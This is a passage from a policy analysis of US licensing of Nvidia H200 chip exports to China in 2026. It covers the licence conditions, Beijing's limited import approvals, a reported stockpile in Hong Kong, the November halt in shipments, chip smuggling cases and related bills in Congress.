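|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | H800, without a licence | Presumption of denial for chips over the thresholds | No | None | None | None |
| October 2023 | H20, without a licence | Presumption of denial for chips over the thresholds; notification for the middle band | No | None | None | None |
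| April 2025 | Chips with less bandwidth than the H20 | Licence required for the H20; no published criteria | No H20 buyers approved | No H20 sales | None | None |
| July and August 2025 | H20, with a licence | Government promised approval; no published criteria | Yes | Not public | None announced | 15% demanded, never paid |
| January 2026 | H200, with a licence | Case-by-case review | Yes | 50% of American sales, and reportedly 75,000 or 100,000 chips per company | Independent laboratory in the United States | 25% tariff |

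The 2022 and 2023 rules mainly restricted chips according to what they could do. If a chip's specifications were under the thresholds, Alibaba could order as many as it wanted, receive them straight from Taiwan and rent them to other Chinese companies. Nvidia did not have to tell BIS about the sale. In 2026 Alibaba could get a far stronger chip than the H20, but only in limited numbers and only if BIS approved Alibaba as the buyer. The chips had to travel through the United States, and Alibaba had to control who used them.

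The earlier rules also restricted particular buyers and uses. Nvidia needed a licence to supply companies on the Entity List, military users or Chinese supercomputers, even with chips under the thresholds. An ordinary Chinese internet company could usually buy those chips without an application. The change to named buyers began before the H200, with the H20 licences of August 2025.

The public thresholds of 2022 to 2025 gave Nvidia a reason to design chips just below them, and it came closer each time. The H800 was 12% under the limit on connection speed, and the H20 was 1.3% under the limit on TPP. The RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia made for China after losing the H20, was 0.1% under the reported limit on memory bandwidth. By contrast, Nvidia had designed the H200 for customers worldwide, and BIS then set limits that fitted it. Because of the link to American sales, a new chip designed only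 for China was also a poor candidate for case-by-case review.

### What became looser

A Chinese company that received 75,000 H200s would have as much computing power as one with about 500,000 H20s.

The H200 looks less exceptional beside the H800, which Chinese companies could buy without a US licence until October 2023. The two have the same computing power. The H200's advantages are in memory and connections:

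| | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Links to other Nvidia chips (GB/s) | 400 | 900 | 900 |

The 2026 terms restored the computing power per chip that Chinese buyers had lost in 2023, without the H800's slow links between chips. But American customers had since moved on to Blackwell, so the H200 was further behind the best American chips in 2026 than the H800 had been in 2023.

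The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also changed its stated aim. In 2023 it wanted to control even weaker chips if they were useful for training AI with military applications. In January 2026 it wrote about maintaining American technological superiority and said its conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding US capabilities or supply. By that reasoning, China could have powerful chips as long as the United States had more and better ones.

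### What became stricter

Nvidia's customers faced far more scrutiny in 2026 than when they bought the H800 or the H20. In a 2023 rule, BIS asked cloud companies for comments on possible know-your-customer (KYC) requirements for screening remote users but did not impose any. In 2026 an exporter had to describe the buyer's KYC procedures to get case-by-case review. The 2026 terms also restricted transferring the weights of models trained on the chips, which the 2022 and 2023 chip thresholds did not.

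Limits on quantity were new for China but not for US chip policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have capped the computing power that many other countries could import. Trump revoked it that May, as Computer Weekly noted, before most of its requirements applied. The framework set no cap for China because license applications for exports there already faced a presumption of denial.

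It is hard to judge from Nvidia's descriptions how tight the limits were in 2026. In a filing for the quarter that ended on 26 April, Nvidia (2026) wrote that its licences covered "small amounts" of H200s for specific customers. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee's records show that BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips by the end of May. Both can be true if most approvals came late in that period, or if Nvidia meant small compared with its worldwide sales.

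The effect on sales is clearer. Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre chips to China in that quarter, compared with $4.6 billion worth a year earlier. For the quarter ending in October 2026, it reported $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales, still only about half the earlier amount. The chips also needed Beijing's approval, so US terms were not the only cause.

The January 2026 rule made the H20's status less clear. The rule's summary says that case-by-case review also covers chips less advanced than the H200. But the binding text applies to chips that need a licence because of their published specifications, and the H20 needed one because of the government's notice to Nvidia. If BIS applied the new policy to the H20 anyway, Nvidia would have had to send a chip it sold freely in 2024 through an American laboratory.

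### What did not change

BIS did not raise the threshold at which a chip needs a licence, and the H200 remained in the most restricted category created in 2023. BIS could therefore tighten its review policy again without reclassifying any chips.

The presumption of denial also remained for stronger chips, including Nvidia's main Blackwell data-centre products. The B200 would have needed a licence under the 2022 rule as well, because its links are three times as fast as that rule allowed. In November 2025, after the government had licensed the H20, Nvidia said it was "disappointed" that it still could not ship Blackwell chips to China, according to TrendForce.

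The government also kept its power to impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, as it had done in August 2022 and April 2025. Nvidia's Chinese customers could not rule out such a requirement on the RTX PRO 5500, the workstation card they ordered in large numbers in late 2026.

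## China's import approvals and the chips delivered

China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) let only small batches of H200s into the mainland. By early November 2026, several large companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while many more were reportedly still in Hong Kong.

### How the NDRC approved purchases

The NDRC draws up economic plans and helps decide where companies build large data centres. It judged each H200 purchase separately, so a company that had received one batch could not be sure of getting another.

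In the first half of 2026 Beijing held back all orders, and Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The first sign of a change came in July, when The Information reported that Beijing would allow limited purchases. Officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, according to the Reuters report on AsiaOne. In mid-August, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers that they could again order products containing H200s, Now Finance reported. But customers could order servers without knowing whether the NDRC would let them into the country.

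DeepSeek is not among the buyers that Reuters or the House Foreign Affairs Committee named as having US approval. The US and Chinese governments may therefore have approved different companies, and a company needed both approvals to bring licensed chips into the mainland.

The Information also reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. That would be less than a quarter of the 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS had by then approved for China. Split equally among ten companies, 200,000 chips would be 20,000 each.

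Even a batch of 10,000 is useful to an AI developer. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of work by H800 chips, which have the same computing power as H200s. With 10,000 H200s, the same work would take:

2,800,000 ÷ 10,000 = 280 hours, or about 12 days

In practice it would take somewhat longer, because chips lose time exchanging results when so many work together. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and developers have since trained models that need far more computing.

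### Why officials preferred Chinese chips for inference

Beijing's preference for H200s in training and Chinese chips in inference has a technical basis. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results continually for weeks, and a software fault or a few broken chips can delay the whole run. Developers therefore value Nvidia's fast connections and well-tested software. Inference divides more easily into separate jobs, with different servers answering different users, so a company can make up for weaker chips by installing more of them.

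The division would also help Chinese chipmakers. A company needs more inference chips as its products gain users, so Huawei and its domestic rivals would get steady orders. Customers would also have a reason to adapt their software to Chinese chips.

It is unclear how officials could enforce this preference. Applicants had to state what they wanted the chips for, but they could use the same H200 to train a model one month and run it the next. The US government had a similar problem with its ban on military use.

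### Why Beijing held back and companies wanted more

Reuters attributed the limits to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on American technology. The US government had abruptly stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, and it could do the same with the H200. A Chinese company that had built its data centres around Nvidia chips would then have no legal way to expand them or replace broken parts.

Beijing also wanted to protect demand for Chinese chips, according to the Financial Times report summarised by Deccan Chronicle. Alibaba would probably buy fewer chips from domestic suppliers if it could import all the H200s that Washington had approved for it, and those suppliers need the revenue to develop better chips.

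But a complete ban would have slowed China's own AI developers. Now Finance's summary of the Financial Times report describes the small approvals as a way to help these developers catch up with American competitors. This explains why Beijing admitted some H200s and reserved them for training, where Chinese chips were furthest behind.

BGR suggested that Chinese companies were managing well without Nvidia. One of its examples is a one-gigawatt data centre opened by the AI developer Zhipu, with clusters of 10,000 chips, none of them Nvidia's. The data centre shows that a Chinese company can build on a large scale with domestic chips, but it is weaker evidence of what companies prefer, because Zhipu is on the US Entity List and could not have bought H200s legally.

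Companies that had a choice wanted more Nvidia chips. They faced rapidly growing demand for AI services, and many of their engineers had written training software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Moving that software to a Chinese chip takes time and can introduce errors. Their large orders for RTX PRO 5500 cards in the autumn suggest that they also wanted Nvidia products for inference, where Beijing preferred Chinese chips.

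### The instruction to use Hong Kong

The Financial Times reported in August that other Chinese technology companies expected approval for batches like ByteDance's and Tencent's. Regulators suggested Hong Kong for the rest of each company's US allowance of up to 100,000 chips.

Deccan Chronicle and Now Finance describe this as permission to use Hong Kong, while the Tom's Hardware headline presents it as a requirement. The difference mattered little to a company that could not get approval to import more chips into the mainland. Hong Kong was the nearest place where it could legally put them, and US terms made it hard to send them to a third country.

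Hong Kong could not take many, however. Now Finance reported that the city lacks enough data centres and that there are concerns about its power supply. If 75,000 H200s need about 100 megawatts, including cooling, each chip accounts for about 1.3 kilowatts:

| Number of H200s | What the number represents | Approximate power needed (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Batch delivered to one company | 13 |
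| 90,000 | Rest of one company's US allowance | 120 |
| 600,000 | Chips reportedly in Hong Kong in early November | 800 |

Storing 600,000 chips in a warehouse takes almost no electricity, but running them would require the equivalent of eight mid-sized data centres. Operators would have to find sites in a crowded city, connect them to the grid and install cooling, which usually takes years.

Distance would not be a serious obstacle, because an engineer in Beijing could start a training run on a server in Hong Kong and download the finished model. Data could be harder to move, because Chinese privacy law treats sending personal information from the mainland to Hong Kong as a transfer abroad.

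The instruction protected Chinese chipmakers mainly because Hong Kong had room for so few H200s. An H200 there can train the same model for ByteDance as one in Beijing, so it replaces just as many Chinese chips. If Hong Kong had enough data centres and power, Chinese companies could have used most of their American allowance there. People who spoke to the Financial Times hoped that Beijing would gradually relax its limits on the mainland.

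### Did the delivered chips reach the mainland?

BGR probably misread the Financial Times report when it claimed that ByteDance and Tencent could use the delivered chips only in Hong Kong. It gave the same delivery figures and US allowance as the Financial Times, and it cited no source of its own for the claim about location.

Other summaries of the Financial Times report agree that both batches entered the mainland. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) also describes the deliveries as imports that China had allowed. All of these summaries rely on the same report, so their agreement confirms only what the Financial Times wrote.

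In separate reporting by Reuters, three people said in November that China had let in some H200s in recent months. One of them said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The Hong Kong instruction therefore applied to the rest of each company's allowance, not to the first batches, though BGR seems to have combined the two.

### Deliveries from July to October

The shipments that Kessler called "trivial" on 14 July were of "H200s and equivalents", as Quaggin reported, so the description also covered AMD's chips.

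The second quarter of Nvidia's 2027 financial year ended 12 days later, in July 2026. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that H200s shipped to customers based in China had brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue. That revenue was $89.0 billion, according to Nvidia (2026), so these H200 sales were worth less than $890 million.

In the next quarter, from 27 July to 25 October, Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales were at least 2.7 times as high, at $2.4 billion. That was only 2.2% of the roughly $108 billion in total revenue the company had forecast for the period.

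The table below converts revenue into a number of chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some chips twice.

| Date or period | Reported deliveries or sales | Approximate number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 14 July | "Trivial" shipments to the mainland and Hong Kong | Not public |
| Quarter ending 26 July | Less than $890 million | Fewer than 30,000 |
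| Up to 18 August | About 10,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent | 20,000 |
| Quarter ending 25 October | $2.4 billion | 80,000 |
| Up to early November | About 10,000 chips each for several companies | 40,000 to 70,000, if "several" means four to seven |

Most of the revenue from the deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent probably came in the October quarter, because BGR dates the deliveries to August and Kessler's testimony suggests that Nvidia had shipped little by mid-July. The revenue could also have come in the July quarter, since 20,000 H200s at $30,000 each would bring in $600 million, which is below the limit of $890 million for that quarter.

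### How many chips the $2.4 billion represents

The closest thing to a public price is Reuters' reported price for eight-chip servers in mainland China. The October 2026 asking price works out to about $110,000 per chip, up from $37,000 a year earlier.

| Price per chip | Basis | H200s sold for $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $110,000 | Asking price on the unofficial market, October 2026 | 22,000 |
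| $37,000 | Asking price a year earlier | 65,000 |
| $30,000 | Assumed price for a licensed buyer | 80,000 |
| $20,000 | Low assumption | 120,000 |

The $110,000 price is a poor guide to Nvidia's revenue because it reflects a shortage in the unofficial market, where resellers keep the markup. Server prices also include ordinary processors, memory, cooling and assembly, which another company may supply. The older price of $37,000 is more useful, but it also dates from a time when Nvidia could not legally sell H200s in China. A licensed buyer probably paid Nvidia less than that, so the estimate of 65,000 chips is more likely too low than too high.

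Kress spoke of licensed "Hopper data centre products", which could include other Hopper chips, such as the H20, as well as H200s. If Nvidia also sold H20s or other equipment under licence that quarter, the number of H200s would be lower.

A total of 65,000 to 80,000 chips is roughly consistent with Reuters' account of deliveries. If Nvidia supplied 10,000 each to ByteDance, Tencent and five other companies, the total would be 70,000. If only four companies received 10,000 each, up to half of the chips implied by the revenue figure would be unaccounted for. Some companies might have received more than 10,000, or Nvidia might have sold some chips to Chinese customers for delivery to Hong Kong.

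The revenue figures do not rule out sales in Hong Kong. In August Kress referred to customers "based in China", which describes the buyers, not where the chips are. Nvidia has also counted Hong Kong as part of China when reporting sales by region.

### The stockpile in Hong Kong

However, the $2.4 billion cannot include most of the 600,000 H200s that two people told Reuters were in Hong Kong in early November. If it did, Nvidia would have received only:

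$2.4 billion ÷ 600,000 = $4,000 per chip

Even with generous assumptions, most of the stockpile must have been unsold at the end of October. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the two quarters came to less than $3.3 billion, which would buy at most 165,000 H200s at a low price of $20,000 per chip. About 20,000 of those went to ByteDance and Tencent on the mainland, so at most 145,000 could have been in Hong Kong. At least three-quarters of the stockpile would therefore not have appeared in Nvidia's revenue.

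This fits the Financial Times' August report that Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mostly reserved for Chinese customers. The summaries of that report do not give the chips' location, but many may have been the chips that Reuters later reported in Hong Kong. A company normally records revenue when a customer takes control of the goods, so Nvidia could have moved chips to a Hong Kong warehouse without recording a sale. Distributors could also have held the chips under agreements to pay only once Beijing approved the imports.

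If Reuters' sources and Kessler were both right, the stockpile must have grown quickly, because Kessler's description included Hong Kong. Nvidia would have had to send about 36,000 chips a week for 600,000 to arrive in the just over 16 weeks between his testimony on 14 July and Reuters' report on 6 November. Alternatively, some of the chips may have reached Hong Kong outside the licensing system and so not appeared in Kessler's figures.

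Cost is another reason for caution about the estimate of 600,000 chips. If Nvidia brought them all through the United States, it owed the 25% tariff on each chip, whether or not it had sold them. At a declared value of $8,000 to $20,000 per chip, the tariff would total $1.2 billion to $3 billion. Nvidia might have paid this if it expected Beijing to relent soon. But the estimate comes from two unnamed people, and neither Nvidia nor the Hong Kong government answered Reuters' questions.

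Even if the stockpile was smaller than that, Nvidia or its distributors could probably have delivered more chips within days of Beijing's approval than the mainland had received all year.

### The halt in November

On 17 November Kress told investors that Nvidia's forecast contained no licensed Hopper products for China. AsiaOne reported that she then said "we are no longer shipping" the products there, which was new. The forecast alone would not have shown that sales were ending, because Nvidia had also left China out of its August forecast, citing "ongoing geopolitical uncertainty".

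Kress did not say when the last shipment left. Nvidia may have stopped days or weeks before the call, so events just before 17 November did not necessarily cause the halt. The company has not explained the halt, and the evidence supports several explanations, some more strongly than others.

Beijing's restrictions are the most likely cause of the halt in shipments. If Reuters' figures are right, hundreds of thousands of chips were already waiting for approval, so Nvidia had little reason to send more. Hong Kong also lacked the data centres to use them. The reported ceiling of 200,000 chips is not enough to explain the halt, because deliveries to the mainland had probably reached less than half that number. But the ceiling was an upper estimate, and the NDRC could have stopped approving purchases long before reaching it.

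Profit may also have played a part. Kress said in August that the H200 shipments to China lowered Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. The company's overall margin was 75%. If an H200 cost $8,000 to make and sold for $30,000, its margin would be 73%, but a $5,000 tariff would cut that to 57%. Nvidia also faced sharply rising memory prices and expected supply to fall short of demand until at least January 2028, so making more H200s for China could have used parts that would earn more in newer products. This is a better reason to stop making H200s than to stop selling those already in storage, which could still be sold at a profit.

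Huang, who had lobbied for months for the H200 sales, resigned in the same week, on 12 November. On the day of the earnings call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risks, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Harvey Jones, the new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported. Directors could have decided that sales of about 2% of revenue did not justify the legal and political risk, but neither Jones nor Kress is reported to have linked the committee to the halt.

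The Commerce Department's new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies is a weaker explanation. It came out on 16 November, a day before Kress described a halt that had already begun. The rule could have made Nvidia more cautious about its Chinese customers, but no reported provision required the company to stop licensed shipments.

The House committee released the licensing records two days after the announcement, so the release cannot have prompted the announcement directly. Nvidia could still have known that the committee was examining its sales.

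### After Huang's return

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November, and Kress remained chief financial officer. The board said it had received input from senior US officials and was confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). The article includes nothing about H200 sales.

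Huang's support for selling chips to China made a reversal more likely, and President Trump, who had approved the H200 sales, also backed Huang's return. But lawmakers who objected to the reinstatement called for Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop buyers from diverting legally exported chips to China, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention in China* (2026). The bill would not by itself end licensed sales.

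By 5 December, neither Nvidia nor the Chinese government had announced a change that would restart deliveries. Huang could reverse Nvidia's decision to stop shipping, but only the Chinese government could approve imports into the mainland.

If Beijing continued to refuse, Nvidia could bring any chips it still owned in Hong Kong back to the United States or sell them in other countries where US rules allow it. Unlike the H20, the H200 has customers in many countries. Nvidia would lose the tariff it had already paid, but with customers elsewhere waiting for computing power, it might not lose the sales.

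## Whether the conditions protected US interests

Supporters of the H200 sales made four main claims: an older chip would not let China catch up in AI, sales would keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software and hold back Chinese chipmakers, the conditions would keep the chips from military users, and American customers would lose no supply. Nvidia probably delivered only 65,000 to 80,000 H200s before it stopped, less than a tenth of what BIS had approved. That was too few to test the first three claims properly, but the fourth depends on how many chips Nvidia made, not on how many reached China.

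### Could China catch up with an older chip?

When BIS issued the January 2026 rule, it quoted Kessler as saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". ITIF, a think tank that favoured the sales, gave the technical argument in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). It pointed out that the Hopper generation dates from 2022, that Blackwell had since overtaken it, and that Nvidia planned to release a further generation, Rubin, in 2026.

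Critics answered that a company can make up for having older chips by buying more of them. It takes about 2.3 H200s to match the computing power of one B200. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the important question was whether China got a few hundred thousand such chips or several million. Developers need chips for experiments and serving customers as well as training. OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research.

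IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that the 50% limit would allow about 890,000 chips, half of American sales of H200s and MI325Xs in the previous year. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) put the maximum at one million. By the end of May, BIS had approved 879,868 chips, just under the IAPS estimate.

The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), said that almost 900,000 H200s would be more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. Chinese output would then be worth less than 450,000 H200s. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. The range depends on whether Blackwell chips are rated by their speed with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Combining the two estimates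 gives a rough idea of what the exports could change:

| H200s added in China | Increase in China's new computing power | US advantage in new computing power |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 21 to 49 times |
| 80,000 (upper estimate of deliveries) | At least 18% | At most 18 to 42 times |
| 879,868 (all approved chips, counted as H200s) | At least 196% | At most 7 to 17 times |

The table leaves out chips that China already had and those its companies rented abroad. Chinese output is also uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* made the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei alone would produce two million AI chips in 2026. Based on their announced specifications, those chips would be equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.6 million H200s. In that case, the approved chips would add 54% to 87% to Huawei's output instead of tripling China's.

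The United States stays well ahead in total on any of these figures. But a national total is a poor guide to what one Chinese developer could do, because American companies divide their chips among many competing projects and hundreds of millions of users. The Institute for Progress expected Hopper chips to remain usable for training the most advanced models throughout 2026. Khawam (2026) wrote in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that nearly 900,000 of them would be enough to train models that match or exceed the best American ones. The reported limit of 75,000 or 100,000 chips per company therefore mattered more to the risk of a Chinese company training such a model than the age of the chips did. The batches of 10,000 that companies received were too small to show whether that limit was low enough.

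### Would sales hold back Chinese chipmakers?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into developing its own, according to Khawam. Kessler likewise said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and Huang has long opposed blocking them. They reasoned that developers who write software for Nvidia's CUDA platform tend to buy Nvidia's next chip too. A customer who switches to Huawei gives Huawei revenue and helps it find faults in its software.

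Some evidence suggests that the restrictions helped Chinese chipmakers find customers and investors. *The Nvidia way*, an Economist article from December 2025, reported that Cambricon's share price had more than doubled that year and that shares in its rival Moore Threads had risen over 400% on their first day of trading. By August 2026 James judged that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market. ITIF concluded that the American ban had given Beijing what it wanted, because Chinese leaders preferred companies to buy domestic chips even if those chips were worse.

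Chinese chipmakers were limited more by production capacity than by demand. They could not use TSMC's most advanced processes or buy the best chipmaking machines, and US restrictions cut them off from the fast memory that large models need. The Institute for Progress expected Huawei's output to fall well short of domestic demand. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to Alibaba adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that, even on generous assumptions, Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027.

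The gap between individual chips is smaller. The Huawei figures below are the specifications and planned release dates the company announced in September 2025.

| Chip | Release | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 141 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,800 | 3,200 | 128 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 128 |
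| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 144 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | 16,000 | 9,600 | 288 |

Nvidia's H200 has 24% more computing power than Huawei's 910C and about twice as much as Huawei's 2026 chips. The Institute for Progress, cited in The Economist, expects Huawei to match the H200 only in late 2027, when the Ascend 960 is due. These specifications don't cover software and reliability, where developers generally consider Nvidia's lead larger.

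Supporters of sales can reply that a shortage today does not determine what happens in five years. Steady demand for Chinese chips lets their makers finance new factories, and engineers who have rewritten their software for Huawei have less reason to return to Nvidia. But this argument holds only if Beijing lets Chinese companies choose their chips, and it had already told them to favour domestic ones for inference. Khawam noted that officials had also reportedly made some companies buy Chinese chips alongside imported ones. Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said in January that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". Beijing could therefore use H200s to ease the shortage while still protecting Huawei's market.

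Early in 2026 Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the choice of buyers and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called China's refusal to import the chips "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Beijing was still refusing large imports in November, which makes a lasting preference for domestic chips more likely, although it may have hoped for access to Blackwell.

The large orders for RTX PRO 5500 cards support Sacks's view that CUDA keeps customers loyal. But they also weaken the case for selling the H200, because a much less powerful card appears to have the same effect.

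### Could the conditions keep chips from the military?

The administration presented its licence terms as strict, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia "must live with" them. But BIS had few ways to check what happened in Chinese data centres, and CNAS called the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. IAPS concluded that the sales would also contribute to military AI, because it was not feasible to control who used the chips and for what. McGuire wrote that no policy on selling AI chips to China could be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security", and proposed banning all such sales.

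The choice of buyers can be judged without waiting for deliveries. BIS cleared ZTE Kangxun, part of the telecoms company ZTE, to buy H200s, according to a July Reuters report cited by Forkast. In 2018 BIS banned both companies from buying American goods after ZTE made false statements about punishing employees involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. This is a poor record for a buyer whose own statements would be much of the evidence of its compliance. But the settlement that ended the ban required ZTE to pay for ten years of monitoring by compliance monitors BIS chose, so BIS may know more about ZTE than about most Chinese companies.

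Even perfect enforcement would not stop the sales from helping the Chinese military indirectly. If ByteDance trains a model on H200s, it needs fewer Huawei chips, and a military institute can buy the chips ByteDance no longer needs. This effect would be small if the military already gets all the domestic chips it wants, which is possible because Beijing can give it priority.

The evidence made public by early December 2026 mainly concerned questionable buyers, not military use of licensed H200s. This offers little reassurance, because most of the delivered chips had been in China for only a few months and an outsider would find it hard to detect a military user renting them.

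### Did American customers lose supply?

Republican Senator Jim Banks' office says in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the January 2026 rule implemented the main idea of his GAIN AI Act, an unsuccessful 2025 bill to give American buyers priority.

CSIS's *Export Controls* describes the worry that new H200s for China would take the place of better chips for American customers. Whether they do depends on which input is scarce. A B200 contains two processors, each about as large as the H200's single one, and uses 180 GB of the same type of memory, compared with the H200's 141 GB. The materials for 100 H200s could therefore have produced:

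| Scarce input | B200s possible instead of 100 H200s | Computing power compared with 100 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Processors from TSMC | 50 | 14% more |
| Fast memory | 78 | 78% more |
| Neither | None, because Nvidia could make both | No loss |

If memory is the bottleneck, American customers lose almost two units of computing power for each unit sent to China. The comparison is harder for Rubin chips, which TSMC makes with a newer process than H200s. The two chips therefore compete less for processor production, but they can still compete for memory, because memory makers can move factory capacity from one chip's memory to the other's.

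The long shortage Nvidia forecast in August and the rise in memory prices make some displacement more likely. Nvidia could reply that it used only spare capacity or chips already in stock.

Making the chips used capacity at TSMC and the memory makers whether or not Beijing let them in, so the small number of deliveries doesn't settle whether the conditions protected US interests. If about 600,000 H200s were really waiting in Hong Kong, neither country was using those chips, which had as much computing power as 264,000 B200s. American companies might not have wanted these older chips at Nvidia's price, but those short of computing power could have used them. The production and order data that could show how many American orders Nvidia delayed, if any, are confidential.

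### Smuggled chips

Three people told Reuters in November that small, unspecified quantities of H200s had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes, AsiaOne reported. The asking price of an eight-chip H200 server roughly tripled in the year to October, to more than 6 million yuan, even though licensed chips had begun to arrive. The legal deliveries were evidently too small to relieve the shortage.

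Banned Blackwell chips were also for sale. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported asking prices in Shenzhen of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price. A smuggler who bought one in the United States for about $600,000 could make up to $2.8 million before other costs. Such prices show that enforcement makes chips scarce, but they also give smugglers more reason to try. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that the price of servers with five-year-old A100 chips tripled to as much as $82,000 after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze earlier in the year.

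Prosecutions give a minimum for the scale of smuggling. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the US Justice Department said that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or half the size of one of the batches that Beijing later allowed in legally.

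Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang first publicly acknowledged chip smuggling at the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

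Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's testimony did not establish how many chips had reached China illegally. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, called that number the most important thing the hearings could have revealed. Two days earlier, House investigators had questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. In their summary, they counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

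Senators asked in particular about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips. Citing the New York Times, McGuire writes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singaporean company. Three weeks before that transfer, BIS had restricted chip sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Its suppliers needed no licence because it was not formally a Chinese company. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed still received chips from other Nvidia customers. Huang said that at the time he did not know Megaspeed was diverting chips.

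The H200 conditions could not have prevented either kind of diversion, because neither the smugglers in Texas nor Megaspeed's suppliers had applied for an H200 licence. Smuggling is also not evidence that licensed buyers such as Tencent broke their terms. A licensed buyer could break those terms by renting a chip to a military user, without moving the chip.

Larger legal sales might have lowered unofficial prices and made smuggling less profitable. But they would also have put more H200s into the hands of Chinese resellers and made it harder for investigators to tell licensed chips from smuggled ones.

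### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, congressional leaders planned to attach three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last approval they needed was from Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott gave it on 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing. The bills were not yet law, but McGuire expected Congress to pass them by the end of the year.

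| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Agreed for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines in China | Agreed for the defence bill |
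| Remote Access Security Act | Bring some foreign use of chips over a network under export controls | Before Congress in February; the AI OVERWATCH Act now also addresses remote access |
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China | Dropped from the previous year's defence bill |

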